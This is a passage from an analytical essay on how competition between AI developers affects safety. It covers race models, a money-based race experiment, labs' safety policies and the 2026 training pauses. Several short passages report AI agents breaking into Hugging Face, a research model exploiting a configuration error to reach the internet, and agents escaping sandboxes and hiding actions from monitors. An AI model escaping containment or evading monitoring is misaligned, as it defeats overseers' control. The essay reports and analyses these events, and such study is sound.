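Han and colleagues report that their results hold with more than two teams, except that an upper boundary shifts. Extending the two-team comparison to five teams suggests that this boundary could rise from 78% to about 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%. This is a calculation from the same assumptions, not a figure from Han and colleagues. The upper boundary rises because a safe team in a group of five gets a share only if the other four are safe too, while one careless team among four safe ones takes the whole prize. The danger would therefore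 have to be much greater to keep larger groups careful without outside help.

The length of the race also matters, because if the final prize is very far off, the income from each step counts for more than winning. Safe teams then do well as long as carelessness is dangerous enough or outsiders detect it often enough. A company that expects to sell useful products for thirty years faces different incentives from one that expects a single decisive breakthrough in three years, even with the same number of rivals.

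The main weakness of this model as a guide to catastrophe is that the setback falls on the careless team. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries when the teams shared the damage. But they measure welfare as the average payoff of those teams, which excludes harm to the public. Including the public's losses would make the range in which everyone should take the risk much smaller.

### Firms that race for something they don't want

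In each of those models, an added team brings its own resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, such as computing power and skilled staff. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. When more firms split the pool, they move resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

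The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit everyone, including firms that had stayed out, so a firm might as well take part and hope to win.

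An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if two others are going to build it anyway, a third firm has an expected payoff of −80 if it stays out and −60 if it joins with a one-third chance of winning. Joining is still the better choice for that firm even if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 48%.

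This fits the behaviour of AI executives who warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions to speed up development. It doesn't prove that they are above the critical number, because executives who expect to gain from AGI could behave the same way for other reasons.

Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous and a crowded one safer.

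Their model also allows for a newcomer that makes the race safer. A publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the other models, newcomers have the same motives as everyone else, and much of the harm they do comes from that assumption. The assumption wouldn't apply to a founder who is indifferent to winning, although investors might not let her stay indifferent.

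The models disagree on whether the threat of a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because every player faces the same risk, so it cancels out when each decides how early to deploy.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, a worse disaster leads developers to take more precautions, because it lowers enmity (*e*), which measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. High risk also rules out endless racing in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what a developer can change. Fear gives a developer a reason to wait if its own care lowers the risk, but not if rivals will cause the same catastrophe whatever it does.

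### The price of one month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies the decision to wait. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. Going faster leaves less time for safety research before each new level of capability.

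In one model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If no catastrophe occurs, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5.

Suppose one of *N* laboratories considers taking another month.

1. The month makes a catastrophe less likely. Let *V* be the amount by which the total hazard would fall if every laboratory took the extra month. (Hazard adds up over time, and small amounts of it are close to a probability.) One laboratory's month lowers the hazard by only *V*/*N*. This protects all the laboratories, but the one that waits counts only the protection of its own stake.
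2. The month costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate, because later income is worth less.
3. The month also lowers its odds of winning, which costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

The laboratory waits only if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition:

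*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A month of delay is worthwhile to a laboratory only if its benefit exceeds the right-hand side. Under a common rule, which limits every laboratory at once, nobody's odds of winning would change and every stake would count, so the threshold would be just *r*. Without such a rule, each laboratory ignores the part of the added risk that falls on others. This hazard externality raises *r* to *Nr*, and the contest for the prize adds the rest of the right-hand side.

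Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month. With three laboratories, the hazard externality raises the hurdle to 0.75% and the contest raises it to 8.3%, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Each laboratory would refuse a month's delay even if it lowered the total hazard by eight percentage points. The table shows how the results change with the number of laboratories. The first row follows from the formula, which gives a hurdle of *r* when *N* = 1, the same as under a common rule.

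| Laboratories | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power used to advance capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

As in the first version of the race in Armstrong and colleagues, the second developer adds most of the danger, here 47 points. The third adds 22 points and the fourth adds six. The fifth adds none, but only because four laboratories already spend everything they can on research.

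These percentages follow from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He then chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The 75% for three laboratories is therefore an input, and the model calculates how that percentage changes when a laboratory joins or leaves.

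In the first row, a lone laboratory would almost stop its research for years, which shows how extreme the scenario is. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best such rule would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. Gan also tried a full-speed risk of 25% with three laboratories, where a common rule lowered the risk to 3.8%.

The table also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed, and that the laboratories divide this hazard among themselves. Gan tried a variant in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard. A laboratory's share of the danger then doesn't shrink as others join, and the prize is a smaller part of what is at stake. The hurdle is highest with three laboratories, at 8.3%, and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so each laboratory can become slightly more careful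 as the field grows beyond three. But total risk still rose with each addition from one laboratory to five, because there were more of them. Gan presents this as a numerical result for his scenario, not a general rule.

The case against many projects assumes that developers gain from being first and that the harm is shared. The model can also test these two premises separately. With three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed didn't affect who won the prize. It would fall to 33% if each laboratory still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard that its own research adds. The danger in this scenario therefore depends on both premises, and weakening either one would greatly reduce it.

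The model's third premise is that safety takes time. Waiting helps only because safety knowledge grows every month. Without that growth, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because a longer period would only prolong exposure to danger. Someone who thinks the important safety lessons come only from building more capable systems should put less weight on these results.

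### What the models leave out

In all these models, rivalry can make developers less careful, but the models differ in whether a newcomer adds resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide a fixed pool, while in Gan's, each laboratory has its own computing power. A fixed pool is probably more realistic over a year or two, because chip factories take years to build and a new laboratory has to outbid existing ones for chips and staff. Over ten years, however, a promising newcomer can attract money and people that would otherwise have gone to another industry.

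The models leave out most of the ways an additional developer could help. In them, newcomers don't bring a new safety method that others could adopt, find faults in a rival's system, or contain a rival's failure. The models therefore quantify the harms of having more projects but almost none of the benefits, so they aren't enough to determine how many projects there should be.

The models can be used to estimate how large the benefits of having several laboratories would have to be to offset the risks of racing. If three laboratories together face a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, and fail independently, each has about a 37% chance of failing. By the containment formula used earlier, they would have to contain more than 99% of each other's failures to be as safe as one laboratory at the slow pace. Two racing laboratories would be less safe than the single laboratory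 even with perfect containment, because both would fail together about 10% of the time, while the single laboratory would fail only 6% of the time.

In Gan's milder case, with a full-speed risk of 25%, three laboratories would need to contain about 86% of each other's failures, compared with about two-thirds for three unhurried projects that each had a 10% chance of failing. Several projects could therefore still be justified despite racing, but defenders would have to contain a much larger share of failures.

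Protection can also lead developers to take more risks. If every laboratory in Gan's main scenario had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, each would raise the share it devotes to capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Laboratories that trusted their rivals to contain an accident might react the same way.

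The models probably understate the risk from a lone developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know exactly how safe they are, and a team without rivals chooses complete safety and gets it. A real developer with no competitors could spend ten years on its work and still be wrong about whether its method made the system safe. Independent projects are most valuable against such errors, which can't occur in a model where care always works.

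The models also assume that developers respond to incentives as the mathematics predicts. Managers may be more cautious than predicted because they feel responsible for strangers, or less cautious because they underestimate the danger. Experiments with people can test this assumption more directly than further modeling can.

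## What the evidence shows about competition and safety

Evidence that competition makes AI less safe would have to show a developer taking less care because of a rival. A safety failure at a company that has rivals is not enough. For example, OpenAI had many competitors when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the flaw they exploited could have existed even if OpenAI had been the only AI developer. A rushed launch is not enough either, because a company with no rivals but impatient investors would also want to launch early.

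The ideal test would compare how carefully a developer checks the same model when it has a close rival and when it doesn't. Nobody can run that test on a company, but researchers can watch volunteers in a simplified race.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told each to act as a company in a technological race. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

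The rounds themselves were worth few points. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

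The first three rows of the table are calculated from the rules and show what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The last row shows what people actually did from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |
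| Both always unsafe | 61 points | 27 points | 7 points |
| Share of choices that were unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

A player can beat a rival who is always safe by playing a single unsafe round, so doing so is advantageous at every level of risk. But if both players are always unsafe, they end up far poorer at the two higher risk levels than two safe players would. People in the 90% group still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

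Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People who faced a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, acted somewhat less safely than the rest, by about a third of a standard deviation.

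The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these predictions failed. The clearest result was that unsafe choices were more likely when a rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. In a basic version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

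The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, and the effect appeared only in some situations. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result barely reached statistical significance, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the same estimates imply that each step behind lowered the odds by 16% to 19%.

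The effect of the rival's last move may also be smaller than it looks. Some pairs probably fell into choosing unsafely early on, and in such a pair each player's choice predicts the other's even if neither is reacting to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice by only about a third for a player who had just been safe, and the result fell slightly short of statistical significance.

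Even if the result were firm, it might not apply to companies. Every participant had one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rival first appears or when there are five competitors instead of two. The prize was also enormous compared with the income from each round, and a lead of half a step won all of it. AI companies that lose the lead keep most of their customers, so the game probably exaggerates the pressure in today's market. The game is closer to a race in which the first company to reach AGI takes everything.

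The experiment may understate the danger in two other ways. The setback hurt only the winner, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt outsiders, so a company has less reason to be careful than the players had. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, which companies usually can't do. In November 2026, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that can't see a rival's precautions may wrongly assume the rival is careless and act on that assumption.

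The experiment is reasonable evidence that many people become careless when others are, as the copying strategies in race models assume. It provides little evidence of how strongly a company with a board, lawyers and a safety team would react in the same way.

### What developers have written about their rivals

Companies have put some of their reactions to rivals in writing. When OpenAI revised its safety framework, it added that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

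Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the update appeared. But there is a serious argument for it. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the model with the weakest safeguards, so once an unguarded model is available, strict safeguards on an equally capable one prevent little harm and mostly inconvenience honest users.

That argument works for misuse but not for misalignment. A second misaligned system adds danger even if one is already loose, so a rival's recklessness doesn't justify taking less care over a model's goals. The clause also ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful company able to build a high-risk system, and that standard is likely to fall as the number of companies grows.

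The clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI's complaint that it does not know other laboratories' standards suggests that the first condition would be hard to meet.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not provide the protections that its models' abilities called for. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

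Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that general commitment and gave a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now promises to delay in two situations:

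1. It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

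Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but not necessarily to delay. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments about competitors.

Both promises become weaker as the number of close rivals grows. With more companies near the front, Anthropic is less likely to have a clear lead. In June 2026 it was almost level with OpenAI, so the first promise would hardly have applied. The second depends on every relevant competitor showing that its protections are strong. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two competitors, 33% with five and 17% with eight. If neither condition is met, or if nobody can tell, the policy leaves Anthropic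 free to continue.

This is the clearest documentary evidence that rivals affect safety commitments, because the company named them as its reason for withdrawing one. But Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of what competitors might do, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It kept other promises that don't depend on competitors, such as maintaining at least its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

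Competition may not have been the only reason for the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Earlier versions of the policy had also left room for revision if other developers did not accept similar limits. And a company that wanted more freedom for commercial reasons could say that its rivals might not stop, because that explanation sounds respectable.

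### Reports of shorter testing

A developer can change a promise without changing its work, so reports about the work matter more. The best-documented early case is Google, which had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it to the public, partly because it feared harmful and false answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI, and planned to approve products faster. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March.

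This is close to the kind of evidence that would support the argument against many projects. Google had the technology both before and after a rival's launch, and an internal document recorded a change in how much risk the company would accept. However, the risks were mainly to Google's reputation and users, not to the world.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google's plans influenced the date. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners on safety.

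In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days to test new models, instead of the months it once gave them. According to the newspaper, GPT-4 testers had six months before the model's release in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI published its revised framework a few days later, and The Decoder reported the two together.

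OpenAI's explanation is that its tests have changed. It says its models now improve more often, sometimes without a large new training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up, and its experts still examine models in depth. This is plausible, since a computer can run in an hour tests that once took people a week, and a small update may need less scrutiny than a model built from scratch. But people who use models at length can find problems that automated tests don't cover, and a few days gives them little time to do so.

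OpenAI's tests became shorter when competition became closer, as one would expect if close competition shortens testing. But over the same period OpenAI also automated its tests, released models more often, raised far more money from investors and lost several of its senior safety researchers. Any of these changes could have shortened the tests even without competition.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

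If competition always forced developers to hurry, none would stop work on its own. In 2026 three of them did.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside companies, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during such tests |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
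| By mid-September | Meta | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

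The August pause followed signs of growing risk, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

A permanent need for extra computing power like this may slow a company more than a pause that makes the news. If the extra power came out of a fixed budget, and progress were proportional to the power that remained, OpenAI would lose about two months of progress a year. The true loss is probably smaller, since progress also depends on ideas and the company can buy more chips. But it would have to be very small to be less than the loss from two weeks without training.

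Anthropic announced its own stops in a post on 31 August. The Irregular tests had alarmed both companies that summer. They slowed at about the same time because they had similar problems, and neither needed the other's example to do so.

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the pause began.

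It is hard to judge from outside whether 11 days was long enough. In OpenAI's exercise, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company was reassured because it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is not a demanding standard. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October. OpenAI alone decided when training could start again, and nobody knows how long a company without rivals would have waited.

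The shelved release and Meta's delay are less well documented. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the Muse delay in September while implying that the wider industry did not need to slow down. He may have been right about Meta, but he also had an interest in showing that it would be careful without being forced.

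Anthropic's second delay is the most interesting, because no accident preceded it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next model needed better alignment and protection against theft than it could provide in November, so it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

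Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Moving staff takes them away from other work, while the delay itself may have required no sacrifice, since outsiders can't check whether the original November date was realistic.

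Part of this work also protects Anthropic, because better security keeps competitors from stealing its model and methods. The company would want some of that security even if it cared nothing about the public. Alignment work that customers never notice is a better test of whether a company will make sacrifices for other people. Amodei gave both security and alignment as reasons, but didn't say how much of the six weeks went to each.

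In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory with two rivals would refuse a month's delay unless the delay made a catastrophe much less likely. Anthropic waited longer than that. Either its managers care about more than Gan assumes, or waiting costs less than Gan assumes. The second explanation is quite likely, because a company that delays training its next AI system can keep selling and improving the current one.

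### Whether rivals slowed and whether pausing cost anything

OpenAI's rivals did not visibly slow down during its pause in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Both companies had trained those models earlier, so the launches are weak evidence of what either was training during the pause, but neither publicly stopped training to match OpenAI.

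OpenAI also did not visibly fall far behind. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level in early September, and by November Anthropic's ranked first and OpenAI's second. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by then, so giving up GPT-6.1 did not keep it out of the market for long.

A loss from pauses this short would be almost impossible to detect. At 14 points a year, a company loses about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index in 11 days and 1.6 points in six weeks, both less than the uncertainty in a single score. But in June, OpenAI was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic, or about eight days of progress. A company that paused for 11 days could therefore still lose the lead, even if it lost little else.

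OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. It had a reason to emphasize the harm, because it was arguing for shared standards that would keep careful companies from being at a disadvantage. The claim is still believable, because idle computers are expensive and researchers fixing security flaws are not improving the next model.

Incidents explain the timing of most of these stops better than competition does. Before both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer stops, a model had gone somewhere it should not have, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after bad test results. None of these companies stopped because its lead had become long enough to be safe, or because a rival had stopped first. Anthropic's November delay fits neither pattern. Amodei had already started a public argument about slowing the whole industry, and he would have looked inconsistent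 if Anthropic had continued at full speed.

The stops are good evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any company from waiting, but they don't show that competition is harmless. A company that stops for 11 days might have stopped for three months if it had been two years ahead. And a company that slows down only after an accident gives no protection if the first accident is a catastrophe.

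Anthropic's written promises and its behaviour also moved in different directions in 2026. It withdrew its general commitment to pause in February, but in November it delayed its next model even though its new policy probably didn't require it to.

### A measured case from biology

Economists have measured how competition affects careful work in fields outside AI. *Race to the Bottom*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), studies structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Few other fields have such objective measures of the quality of each piece of work.

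Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Proteins predicted to attract more attention drew more competing teams, which finished faster but produced lower-quality structures.

The race probably caused at least part of the decline in quality for important proteins, though these proteins may also be harder to work on. To test whether difficulty explained the decline, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded, exist to solve many structures, and are less concerned with publishing first. If difficulty alone were the cause, these groups' work on important proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less.

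In another study of the same field, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured how much a team loses when a rival publishes first. The scooped team's paper was 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received about 20% fewer citations, but it still got about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected the penalty to be larger than it is. People may therefore rush even when first place is worth only slightly more than second, if they believe the gap is much larger.

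AI developers, too, might overestimate the harm of falling behind. Companies that lost the lead have so far survived, yet executives speak as if a few months could decide everything. They could be wrong about the next model but right about AGI, because the first company to build it might be able to stop the others from working, which no discovery in structural biology makes possible.

The harm also falls on different people. A poor protein structure misleads other scientists and may embarrass its authors, but someone can determine it again. Any expert can judge its quality, which gives scientists a reason to take care even when they are in a hurry. An AI company's carelessness about rare catastrophes is much harder to see, and outsiders would bear most of the damage. For both reasons, rivalry should reduce care more in AI than in biology. On the other hand, a catastrophe could also kill the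 people who caused it, and governments watch AI companies more closely than they watch crystallographers. The two fields differ too much to apply a number from one to the other.

### The missing comparison

Hill and Stein could compare hundreds of teams that worked on different proteins with similar methods. Researchers can't make that kind of comparison for AI, because there is one frontier and nobody has seen the same technology develop with fewer developers. In 2023, OpenAI had a long lead, but its models were also weaker, it had fewer investors and the public was less worried. Comparing that year with 2026 therefore can't separate the effect of close rivals from the effects of these other changes.

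AI also has no equivalent of the structural genomics groups, which would be a publicly funded laboratory near the frontier that gains little from being first. If one existed, researchers could compare how long it and its commercial rivals tested models of similar ability. The laboratory would differ from its rivals in other ways, such as pay and political pressure, but the comparison would be far better than any available now.

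Existing AI companies could provide useful evidence on whether competition shortens testing. Each company knows how long it planned to test a model, how long it actually did, and whether a competitor announced a launch in the meantime. If tests regularly became shorter in the weeks after a rival's announcement, and not at other times, that would be strong evidence that rivals cause the cuts. Evaluators inside the companies could collect these dates without revealing anything about how the models work.

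## Agreements that slow several developers together

If competition does lead developers to cut testing short, they could agree to slow down together. Such an agreement would remove the reward for speed while keeping several projects, with whatever variety and scrutiny they bring. It could work because a company that refuses to wait alone may be glad to wait if its rivals do too.

### What makes cooperation possible

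Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe racing at the expense of safety as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off taking care but each expects to gain by taking less. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices, or harm it, as when factories pollute because cleaner ones would go out of business. The paper compares a safety race to pollution if the race makes AI less safe than both the public and the companies want.

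Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't usually cut safety to the bare minimum needed to sell a drug. Askell and colleagues think this is mainly because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. An agreement among AI companies would have to provide some of that incentive while AI law is still developing.

They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The last column of the table compares each with the evidence from 2026.

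| Condition | Meaning | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to keep their word | Weak, since OpenAI complained that it didn't know its rivals' standards |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | Probably strong, since they would avoid a disaster and could go on selling |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Fairly strong for pauses of a few weeks, unknown for longer ones |
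| Low advantage | A company that cheats gains little | Fairly strong while leads last a few months, perhaps not close to AGI |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody cooperates | Strong, if a catastrophe would hit every company |

Trust is the weakest of the five factors, and companies can improve it without agreeing on anything else by letting outsiders see more of their work. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint research, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. If AI executives overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, as structural biologists did, accurate information might slow them down without any agreement.

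Very fast progress would make cooperation harder, because companies that expect one decisive breakthrough may never get the chance to punish a rival for cheating, as they could if they expected to compete for decades.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI, which promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this promise would lower enmity and make the race safer, because a company that will join the winner loses less by coming second.

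The clause in OpenAI's charter about assisting a rival is weak because OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough to help. It would work best with one clear leader that everyone trusted. When two companies are weeks apart, each can sincerely believe that the other should assist it. The charter left the details to later agreements, and in late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer.

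### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two companies that care only about profit can hold each other back without a contract or a government. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1.

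If the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

The companies can race, with both developing at full speed forever, or they can pace. Pacing usually means that the leader stays at the threshold as it rises, the follower catches up, and the two then move up together. In the simplest version, the hazard is λ at any distance above the threshold, and the outcome depends on two comparisons.

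1. If both companies pace instead of racing, each one's profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the loss from its own slower progress is partly offset by its rival's. In return they avoid the hazard λ. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).
2. If a leader slows down for a while but its rival races regardless, the leader's profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, because it gets nothing back. It will still slow down if λ > (1 − *g*)α.

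Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. (The numbers are invented, and all the rates are continuous.) The boundaries are then 10% and 20% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| From 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

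If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 10%, making restraint possible at lower levels of danger. Companies that care more about the distant future are at least as willing to pace as those that care less.

An agreement could do the most good in the middle range, where both companies would prefer to pace but each will do so only if it expects the other to respond in kind. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. The loss is small, but a company that cares only about profit would still race. A credible public promise might change what the companies expect of each other, even without changing the technology.

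Even the low range is worrying, because "low" means a hazard that profit-seeking companies will accept, and a disaster costs them only their future profits. In the example, they would race at a hazard of 8% a year, which hardly anyone outside the companies would tolerate. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

Developers may keep racing even when the hazard is high. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader races on, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much. Two evenly matched companies can also get stuck racing, because if one expects the other to race, it can't keep the most capable AI below the threshold by slowing down on its own.

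### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies often have AI models that their rivals haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a rival learns about new capabilities only when the company deploys them, after a delay of *L*. A company that secretly races can then build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. The rival can punish it by racing too, but the lead remains.

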